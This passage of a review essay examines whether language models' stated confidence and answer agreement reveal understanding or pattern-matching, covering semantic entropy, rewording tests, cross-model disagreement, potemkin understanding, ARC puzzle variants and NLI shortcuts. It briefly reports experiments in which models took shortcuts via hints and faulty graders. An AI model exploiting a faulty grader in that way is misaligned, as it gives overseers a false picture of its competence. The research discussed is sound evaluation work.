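These gains and losses are uncertain. Dai and Wang calculate d′ from the confidence ratings, so Cacioli's objection to the M-ratio may apply here as well. Meta-d′ alone was also highest on the 0–20 scale for every model, but it depends on which ratings count as high. Dai and Wang set this cut-off at 90% of the way up the scale, and at 95% in a second analysis. If a model kept writing 95 when the scale changed from 0–100 to 60–100, the 90% cut-off would count those ratings as low instead of high, because 95 is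 only 87.5% of the way up the second scale. AUROC needs no cut-off, so comparing it across the scales would be a fairer test.

The preference for familiar numbers doesn't depend on the cut-off. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% of every model's ratings were still multiples of five, and 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings were well outside the range. If a model is slightly less sure of a matched answer than of an applied one, it will often round both ratings to 95, and the difference will disappear.

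## Agreement among repeated and reworded answers

An evaluator who distrusts a model's ratings can compare its answers instead. Repeating a question shows how much the answer depends on chance, and rewording the question shows how much the answer depends on the wording. Asking a different model shows whether the answer is peculiar to one model. A pattern-matched answer may fail any of these checks, but it can also pass them all.

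### Asking the same question again

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could easily have produced a different one. In their example, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answered KRAS G12C, the correct protein variant, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

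Their method has three steps. The evaluator first samples several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments. A language model then sorts the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "The drug's target is the G12C form of KRAS" belong together, but "It targets KRAS" doesn't belong with them, because it leaves the variant open. The last step is to compute the spread over the groups. Suppose the ten answers about sotorasib fall into three groups:

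| Meaning | Answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| KRAS G12V | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. The grouping matters because models rarely word a sentence the same way twice. Ten differently worded sentences that all name G12C have an entropy of zero if the evaluator groups them, but ln(10), or 2.30, if the evaluator treats each as a separate answer. When token probabilities are available, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead of counting the answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods work about equally well.

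Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping and 0.70 for P(True). The grouping sometimes goes wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the method counted the difference as uncertainty.

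High semantic entropy is some evidence about how a model reached its answer. If a model gives three different answers to one question, it has neither a firmly stored reply nor knowledge that settles the matter, and any right answer among the three is largely luck. Low entropy is harder to interpret, because a model can also consistently repeat an error it learned from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation and do not expect their method to catch them.

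Consistent wrong answers are common. In *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani (2023) put 100 neurology questions to GPT-4 fifty times each. The model gave the same answer more than 75% of the time on 96 of the questions, and 18 of those 96 answers were wrong. Three of its answers to the other four questions were also wrong, so 18 of its 21 mistakes were consistent.

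Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases in which a model's most probable answer and 15 random samples all make the same mistake. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 when all the errors in the test were of this kind, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, since an error that never varies has an entropy near zero and hardly any correct answer can have less. P(True) also did worse on the repeated errors, but its AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.75.

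The same study compared nine model sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, while the number of fully repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, asking the same question repeatedly will reveal a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

### Agreement compared with stated confidence

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026) compared agreement with stated confidence on the same answers. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 100 TriviaQA questions and gave a confidence rating with each answer. In a separate request, the model saw its answer and rated its confidence again. It then answered the question three more times, and the agreement score was the share of those three answers that matched the first. The researchers checked the apparent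 errors by hand and dropped one question, about the origin of French fries, because the right answer is disputed. The table gives the AUROC on the other 99.

| Measure | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Second rating, with the answer shown | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

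DeepSeek made nine errors and Sonnet made eight. For six of these 17 errors, four from DeepSeek and two from Sonnet, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. One of the six named the wrong boxer, and another gave the wrong origin for the ambulance.

Those six errors limit the AUROC that agreement could have reached. A unanimous error has the highest possible score, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. Even if every correct answer had also been unanimous, DeepSeek's AUROC could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × ½)/9, or 0.78, and Sonnet's could not have exceeded 0.88. DeepSeek's actual AUROC of 0.765 is close to its maximum.

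These figures are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors. Moving a single error from the bottom of the ranking to the top changes AUROC by more than 0.1. Averaging the two measures seemed to help DeepSeek and hurt Sonnet, but both changes could easily be due to chance. The questions were also easy for these models, which got more than 90% right. The ratings also depend on how the evaluator asks for them. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for a rating, the ratings for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

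Stated confidence may predict correctness better than agreement does but still reveal less about how the model reached its answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with hints and faulty graders, agreement was the most reliable early sign that a model had taken a shortcut. Those experiments used hard maths and code problems, which a model would often have failed without the shortcut. TriviaQA instead tests recall of facts, and a model can store a mistaken fact as firmly as a correct one.

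### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, repeated their mistakes more when they reasoned at length, even though each attempt could take a different path. Extended reasoning can be switched on or off in these models without changing anything else about them. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Althoubi then scored each problem by the share of matching pairs, as for paraphrase consistency, but counted only the wrong answers.

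Reasoning raised the score in all ten combinations of model and question set. The smaller model's score rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of competition maths problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes made errors on different problems. When Althoubi kept only the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, the score still rose in all nine combinations with enough data.

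Reasoning also cut the share of problems with fewer than half the answers right, from 37% to 14% on average over the ten combinations. A reasoning model is therefore wrong less often, but when it is wrong, its answers are more likely to agree. Weighting the repeated answers by confidence didn't solve this. Althoubi tried it in 280 combinations of method, model and question set, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

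Answers can also agree for reasons unrelated to their content. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where its answers agreed more than 80% of the time. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from a bias toward a position in the list. The exact figures are uncertain because students on a graduate course ran the tests without recording the model versions. Shuffling the options is still an easy way to check how a model reached its answer, since a model that chooses an option for its content should choose it wherever it appears in the list.

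### Rewording the question

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four sets. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to reword each question in several ways, such as by reordering the clauses or using a casual tone. They discarded versions that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove those that changed its meaning. The models always took the most probable next token, so any change in an answer came from the wording, not chance.

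Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but the answers to individual questions changed much more. The next table compares the original wording with the most common result across the rewordings. The counts are calculated from the percentages Faghih and colleagues report, and "not right" includes questions the model declined to answer.

| Model and question set | Right on the original | Lost on rewording | Not right on the original | Gained on rewording |
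|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 398 | 45 | 642 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 309 | 18 | 96 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 912 | 17 | 58 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 207 | 66 | 839 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 65 | 22 | 320 | 22 |

GPT-4.1 lost 45 of its 398 correct answers on SimpleQA when the wording changed, but it also gained 46. Memorising the original wording could explain the losses but not the gains. Faghih and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording can look like memorisation when it is something else.

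A better test follows from their argument. If a model has memorised the original wording, rewording the question should lose more correct answers than it gains. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 does not show this pattern. GPT-4o does, with 66 losses and 30 gains, but it also declined more of the reworded questions (66%, up from 56%), so many of the lost answers may have become "I don't know".

GSM8K is the most suspicious case, because every model scored three to six points lower averaged over all wordings than on the original. Either memorisation or faulty rewordings would produce this drop. When people checked a sample, they disagreed with the automatic checks on about 8% of the GSM8K pairs. If most of those rewordings had changed the problem, they could account for the whole drop. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-5 as an extra check on whether rewordings kept the same meaning.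 The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's result on the original wording differed from its usual result then fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while for the weaker GPT-3.5 it stayed near 13%. Weak models therefore do seem unstable, but faulty rewordings explain part of the apparent instability of strong ones.

When a model answers only one version of a question correctly, Faghih and colleagues take that answer as a sign of latent knowledge, because a model is unlikely to answer an open question correctly by luck. By the behavioural definition, however, knowledge that works for only one wording is close to surface pattern-matching. Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover such knowledge by having models reword each question before answering. On SimpleQA, this raised GPT-4.1's correct answers from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong ones. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%,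 but its wrong answers rose from 48% to 76%, so rewording mainly made it guess more.

Giving consistent answers to reworded questions is no better as proof of understanding. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models five rewordings of each question from six multiple-choice tests. On average, 15% to 30% of the questions received more than one answer. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), but among the smaller models the correlation was negative (−0.51). Four of the weakest models matched one another's accuracy on each test, scoring between 22% and 27%. The most likely explanation is that all four chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent under rewording without using the question at all.

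### Falling accuracy as a sign of memorisation

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, interpret lower accuracy on reworded questions as evidence of memorisation. They had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version was a paraphrase, and the other was an indirect version that replaced names with descriptions, for example identifying a person by something they did. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

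The averages hide movement in both directions:

| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

GPT-4o gained nine points on the paraphrases, but it had written them itself and may have worded the questions to match how it interprets them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The paper attributes this to an unusual form of memorisation, but when a reasoning model does so badly on exam questions, a problem with the answer format is a more likely cause.

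The large drops for Qwen and Llama could reflect memorisation, since MMLU has been public for years. They could also arise because some new versions changed the meaning or the correct answer, which the paper doesn't report checking. The indirect versions are also harder, because the model first has to work out who or what the question is about, and a person who had never seen the originals would probably do worse on them too. The size of the effect is also unclear. The drop on indirect versions averages 7.0 points across models but 11.5 across subjects, even though both averages should cover the same answers and the subjects had about equal numbers of questions.

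Counts of gains and losses for each model would help, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. A comparison with questions that no model can have seen would also help. Lunardi and colleagues tried something similar by comparing older tests with newer ones, since models have had more opportunity to train on the older ones. More models lost accuracy on the older tests, as we would expect if they had memorised answers, but with only six tests the correlation of −0.33 could easily be chance.

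### Asking other models

If a model repeats a mistake however often and in whatever words someone asks, a different model may still answer differently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used this to catch confident errors. Their method needs only the text of the answers and a program that scores how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1. It combines two quantities:

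self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

cross-model disagreement = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to other models' answers

Their sum is the total uncertainty. The model's similarity to itself cancels out, which leaves a simple formula:

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity to other models' answers

Suppose a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its self-disagreement is 0, so repeating the question doesn't reveal the error. Suppose also that three of four other models always say Canberra, the fourth always says Sydney, and different cities count as having no similarity. The model's average similarity to the others is then 0.25, and its total uncertainty is 0.75. If the model instead always said Canberra, while three of the others said Sydney and the fourth said Canberra, its total uncertainty would also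 be 0.75, even though its answer would be right.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies on ten tasks. Both measures used ten answers per question: two from each of the five models for total uncertainty, and ten from a single model for self-disagreement. Total uncertainty had the higher average AUROC on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not much better than chance. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than right ones did, so total uncertainty catches some errors that asking one model repeatedly misses.

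Measuring agreement among answers works best when a question has one correct answer. Two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, and the method counts that difference as uncertainty. It also works less well across models with different strengths, because a model that is right about its speciality will disagree with others that are wrong.

The choice of models matters most when they might share a mistake. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the easiest solution was to use models "trained by different companies". But different companies still train on much of the same public text. If all five models have learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they agree and the total uncertainty is zero. The paper acknowledges that the method can underestimate uncertainty when models share training data or biases.

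There is little evidence on how often different models repeat the same error. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error every time and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Simhi and colleagues also found little overlap between the errors of different models. But the 9.6% comes from comparing a smaller model with a much larger one, which probably knows many answers that the smaller one doesn't. If the smaller model had 200 repeated errors and the larger one had 60, a 9.6% overlap would be about 19 errors, almost a third of the larger model's. A small model is therefore less useful for checking a large one than the 9.6% suggests, and the strongest models have no larger model to check them.

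Tan and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors from a second model's internal activations as it processed the answer. Adding a classifier for a large Llama model's activations to one for Qwen2.5-7B's own raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.88, and using a large Qwen model instead raised it to 0.87. Small Llama and Qwen models raised it to only 0.85 and 0.84. In this one comparison, the second model's size mattered more than whether it came from another company, so part of the benefit may come from the larger models' greater knowledge.

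Agreement between models is also weak evidence about how they reached a correct answer. If a test question appears on many websites, several models may have memorised the answer and agree for that reason.

### What can make an answer stable

Some of a language model's wrong answers to factual questions are as stable as its right ones. In Graham's surveys, by contrast, many of the errors that people had been certain of were less stable than right answers. A stable answer may come from knowledge, a memorised string of words or a settled misconception. The table shows the results expected in each case.

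| Source of the answer | Same question again | Reworded question | Other models | Changed details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer if they know it too | A new answer that is right |
| Memorised string | Same answer | Same answer if the familiar cue remains | Same answer if they memorised the same text | Often the old answer, now wrong |
| Settled misconception | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer if the mistake is widespread | A new answer that fits the mistake |

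A stable wrong answer is not necessarily a sign of surface pattern-matching. The model may have learned something false and be applying it much as it would apply knowledge. For example, a model that consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia may also place the federal parliament there and give directions to it from Sydney airport.

Checking answers against a key reveals the misconception, but knowledge and a memorised answer can look the same in the first three columns. Telling them apart requires editing the question so that the memorised answer becomes wrong, as the gift card does in the car-wash puzzle.

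## Tests of understanding that do not use confidence

An edit like the gift card can separate knowledge from a memorised answer, but someone has to write a suitable edit for every question. Researchers have also proposed more general tests of understanding that do not use confidence. If one of these tests can distinguish correct answers based on understanding from those based on pattern-matching, researchers can use it to check whether confidence ratings do the same.

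### Competence without ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham start from the observation that understanding always has a subject, such as arithmetic or magnetism. They represent a subject as a set of questions, together with how likely each one is to come up. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1. "I don't know" is an answer like any other, and it scores badly for 1 + 1 but well for a problem that nobody has solved. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A model understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

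average score ≥ passing grade

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ limit

Their example values are 0.7 for the passing grade and 0.001 for the limit. The second condition is harder to meet, because good answers can't make up for terrible ones. Suppose a model gives sound travel advice 98% of the time, but the other 2% of the time it tells people who want to wash their car to walk to the car wash without it. The model would pass almost any exam, but its rate of ridiculous answers would be 20 times the limit.

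Both conditions cover every question in the subject, so a tester can only check a random sample. The average score is easy to estimate. If a model averages 0.9 on 100 questions, the tester can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81. Estimating the rate of ridiculous answers takes far more questions because they are rare. If one in every 1,000 of a model's answers is ridiculous, the chance of seeing none in n questions is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 questions that is 37%, so a clean record proves little. The chance falls below 5% only at 2,995 questions. If three ridiculous answers turn up, the tester needs almost 10,000 questions to show that the rate is below the limit. At $10 for each human assessment, that comes to nearly $100,000, and the tester has to repeat the test for each new model.

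Explanations can reduce the number of questions a tester has to sample. If a model multiplies two numbers and supplies the program it used, the tester can check the program once and give credit for every multiplication it covers. If half the questions in a subject are about multiplication and half are about literature, the tester has to sample only the literature questions, and can allow an error rate of 0.002 on them because they are half the subject. It is enough for the model to answer about 1,500 of them without an error.

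Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that this saving assumes the model really used the procedure it gave and would use it on every question the procedure covers. Both assumptions are about how the model reaches its answers, which is what is in doubt here. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also accept only unambiguous procedures, such as code or an equation, because an explanation in prose can be worthless. In November 2023 they told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A started and ended before B ended. They asked whether B or C started first, which can't be determined from this information. ChatGPT argued for B, then argued for C when they asked whether it was sure.

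A 2024 assessment concluded that language models did not understand any nontrivial subject, although most could pass a test on something as narrow as naming capital cities. That conclusion applies to the models of the time, and newer ones would need a new test.

### When a correct definition counts as proof

Teachers trust exams with relatively few questions to show who understands a subject. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* why this works for people but may not work for models.

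They argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that marks every possible statement or example as valid or invalid, and one interpretation is correct. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that only a person with the correct interpretation answers correctly.

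Suppose people hold only three interpretations of a haiku: the correct one (5-7-5), the mistaken 5-8-5, and "any three short lines". The question "How many syllables are in the second line?" is then a keystone, since only people with the correct interpretation will answer seven. A model might have a fourth interpretation, in which it says seven when asked about syllables but accepts lines of any length when it judges or writes a poem. It would then pass the keystone without understanding haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the Potemkin villages, which were said to be façades. Exams designed for people are therefore valid for models if every misunderstanding a model can have is one that people have too.

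In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

To find out how common this is, the researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept, the models then classified examples ("is this a slant rhyme?"), generated examples under constraints (a haiku about friendship that uses the word "shield") and edited examples to fit or not fit the concept. The table shows how often they failed at each kind of task after a correct definition.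 The rows for single fields are averages over the seven models, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Field | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All answers | 27% | 40% | 40% |

The paper's figures for classification are twice those given here, because it doubles the error rate so that flipping a coin would score 1. Its overall figure is 0.55 in the appendix, which corresponds to the 27% here. The main table of the published version gives 0.44, which must be a mistake, since the figures for all seven models are higher than that.

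A model that consistently misunderstood a concept would fail these tasks too, but its answers should be consistent with each other. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether its examples fitted. On average, the models contradicted themselves on 11% of the examples. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other seven averaged 5%, including 1% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

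The paper concludes that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. This conclusion fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet better than those for the other models. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on only 2% of its examples but failed 52% of the editing tasks, so most of its failures probably have another cause. A contradiction can also be a writing slip that the model notices on rereading, as people often do and as GPT-4o seems to have done with "soft".

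A broader version of the test uses questions from MMLU. Whenever a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its answers. It also graded versions of those answers to which it had added a deliberate error. The grade differed from the expected one in 31% of cases, which the paper doubles to give a rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the test misses any wrong answer that the model accepts. But the test also counts arithmetic slips and badly worded questions as misunderstandings, so the true rate could be lower.

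### What the failures measure

The biggest gap in this evidence is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to use them. If many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would also fail these tasks, a correct definition doesn't show understanding in people either, and the comparison loses its basis. The post still treats the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, but it understates them by halving all three columns when the paper had doubled only one.

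Whether models seem to understand less than people can depend on how the people are tested. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues revisited an earlier study that had found models worse than people at understanding simple English statements. They gave people the same material, with and without the chance to reread it, and did not find that models were worse.

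The tasks also measure more than understanding of the concept. Models did worst at classifying examples of psychological biases but best at generating them, and the reverse was true for game theory. Someone who lacks a concept should have trouble with both. One game theory task asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated number and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those in which no player can do better without another doing worse). This requires careful bookkeeping as well as understanding the concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but each had only nine. For the biases, many of the examples to classify were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Some of the models' errors there may be reasonable disagreements.

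Other work confirms that the gap between stating and using knowledge depends heavily on the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests how well models identify what a person in a story knows or believes, and how well they use this to predict or judge the person's behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model got 99.4% of the identification questions right but 27.5% of the behaviour questions. On another set, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, one model did better at a question about how mental states change than at identifying them.

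Even the definition is a less reliable starting point than it looks. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models can detect when someone uses a term in the wrong context but can't reliably judge definitions, and they reject some correct ones. A model that writes a good definition might therefore fail to recognise a correct definition when given one.

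*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) avoids most disputes about scoring by using puzzles that a program can grade. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers added five other uses of the same rule: writing it as a program, telling valid pairs from invalid ones, making a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. Models attempted each of these in a fresh conversation. On 400 public puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid 88% of the time but succeeded at all five other uses only 38% of the time. Kimi K2.5 produced the right grid only 63% of the time but succeeded at all five other uses about as often as Claude (39%).

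Part of this drop is ordinary unreliability. GPT-5.4 succeeded at all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets. Beger and colleagues retested it on 20 puzzles where it had succeeded at everything. Asking for one kind of use five times exposed a failure in 20.2% of trials, and asking for each of the five kinds once exposed one in 25.5%, so repetition alone would have exposed most of the failures.

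The researchers also compared each model's answers with its own program. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. This is expected, because an answer that breaks the rule will nearly always disagree with a program that implements it. The more interesting result is that a model able to write the rule as working code still broke it in other answers. But the model had to work out the rule again in each conversation, and may sometimes have failed to do so.

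### Benchmarks that cues can solve

Some questions in tests of understanding contain cues that let a model answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied this problem in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "The museum opened a new wing in October" contradicts "The museum has never opened a new wing".

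They deleted all the nouns, which leaves "The opened a new in" and "The has never opened a new". Unlike a perturbation, this removes information that a reader needs, so it is success that calls for an explanation. They measured it as the share of above-chance performance that remains:

share retained = (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With three possible answers, chance is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 70% has retained 36.7/56.7, or 65%.

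On MNLI, an old and widely used set of such sentence pairs, the systems that did not reason before answering retained between 36% and 72%. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same systems retained 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

Memorisation is an obvious possible explanation, because MNLI has been online for years. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text for the OLMo models for 13-word strings from each item. They found the first text of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round, but of only 21% in MNLI. If memorisation explained the results, they should have found more of MNLI. Models also handled items no better when their text was in the collection. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, in both directions, and about four would do so by chance. This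 is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but the models may still have seen the items, because the search can't find paraphrased copies.

Shortcuts explain the results better. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence labelled 54% of MNLI correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. People who wrote contradictions for MNLI often used words such as "not" and "never", which remain when the nouns are removed. Three models handled missing nouns best: the two OLMo 3 models and Qwen3.8-27B. Their accuracy fell 2.0 to 7.5 points less on items the classifier got right than on the other items. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "never", accuracy instead fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the items the classifier got right. The other five models didn't show this pattern consistently on MNLI.

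All eight models showed the effect on new items. The researchers took sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other models write second sentences for them, some in the style of MNLI and some without its usual cues. With nouns removed, the models retained 50% to 75% of their performance on the MNLI-style items and 37% to 57% on those without cues. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested retained more on the items without cues. Memorisation can't explain these results, because no model had seen the items. However, the sentences without cues were also longer, and only one volunteer checked most of the labels, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

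A shortcut is therefore a third explanation for a right answer, besides understanding and memorisation. It is a form of surface pattern-matching in which the model has learned that "never" tends to go with contradiction, without storing the item itself. Searching the training data for the item won't reveal the shortcut, and rewording the item may not either if the cue survives. The same models got 93% to 98% of the intact items without cues right, so they can make these inferences when there is no cue to use. A high score on MNLI doesn't show whether they made the inference or used the cue.

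Models can also succeed after a deletion because they already know the subject, rather than because the benchmark contains cues to the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took 1,519 yes-or-no questions about biomedicine and removed the evidence passages that came with them. Models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they already knew the biology.

### Labelling answers by route

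To check whether confidence ratings reflect how a model reached its answers, a researcher needs a label for each correct answer showing whether it came from understanding or pattern-matching. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test doesn't provide these labels, because its result applies to a whole subject. It could show whether models are more confident in subjects they understand, but models are also more often right in those subjects, so the higher confidence might only reflect accuracy.

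Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's classifier only shows that a cue was available, not that the model used it. Researchers can still use it to choose questions, either by dropping the items that the classifier labels correctly or by writing versions in which the cue points to the wrong answer. For example, they could put "The museum has never closed" after a sentence that implies it. A model that still answers "contradiction" has probably relied on the word "never".

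The potemkin test comes closest to what is needed. A researcher could ask for a confidence rating with each definition, keep only the correct definitions, and label each one by whether the model can then use the concept. Because all the definitions compared would be correct, a difference in confidence couldn't merely reflect correctness. Mancoridis and colleagues' design would supply about 211 correct definitions. Difficulty would still be a problem, since a haiku is more familiar than an anacoluthon (a sudden break in grammar). The researcher should therefore compare different models on the same concept, adjusting for how high each model's ratings usually are.

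The grid puzzles would give more data and need no human graders. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 88% of the 400 puzzles and succeeded at all five other uses for 38%, so for at least half of the puzzles it answered correctly but failed at another use. The researcher would compare its confidence in those answers with its confidence in its other correct answers. Each use would have to be tested several times, because a single failure may be chance. Models have probably trained on these public puzzles, so some of the successes may come partly from memory. Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, but no model succeeded at all five uses on more than 8% of them, so the researcher would have at most about four examples of understanding per model.

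## Whether memorised material raises a model's confidence

A model may be more confident in an answer because it has seen the question before. If so, its confidence should fall when someone changes the question enough to make it unfamiliar, and the fall would be evidence that the model relied on memory for the original answer. But the changed question may also be harder or badly worded, and either can lower confidence even if the model memorised nothing. A few studies vary how familiar the material is and record some form of confidence. They differ most in how well they rule out these other causes.

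### Problems that models write for themselves

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, had four models write problems they claimed to be able to solve, then altered the problems and asked again. They compare a model whose confidence comes from memorised solutions to a medical student who has memorised past cases and feels ready for any patient, but may misdiagnose a slightly different case. Such a model's confidence should disappear when the details of a problem change.

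The researchers first prompt the model to write a difficult problem in science, technology, engineering or medicine, complete with instructions, data and equations. In a separate prompt, they give the model its own problem and have it answer with one word, "FEASIBLE" or "INFEASIBLE". They keep only the problems it labels feasible, then change each one in three ways. Gemini 1.5 Flash replaces technical terms with others from the same field, Google Translate turns the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a program alters the numbers in the data by about 15% and reorders the lists. Finally, they give the model the changed problem, which it must either label feasible and solve briefly, or label infeasible and explain why.

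For example, the original question might be how much of a drug remains in a 70 kg patient's blood after six hours. The changed version could name another drug, give the instructions in Spanish and make the patient 80 kg.

The MIRAGE score is the share of changed versions that the model calls infeasible, averaged over its problems:

MIRAGE = (1 / number of problems) × Σ (changed versions called infeasible / changed versions of that problem)

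Suppose each of three problems has three changed versions. If the model rejects all three versions of one problem, one version of another and none of the last, its score is (1 + 0.33 + 0)/3, or 0.44. In the study, each model wrote 34 problems in each field, and each problem had three changed versions, for a total of 408 changed problems per model.

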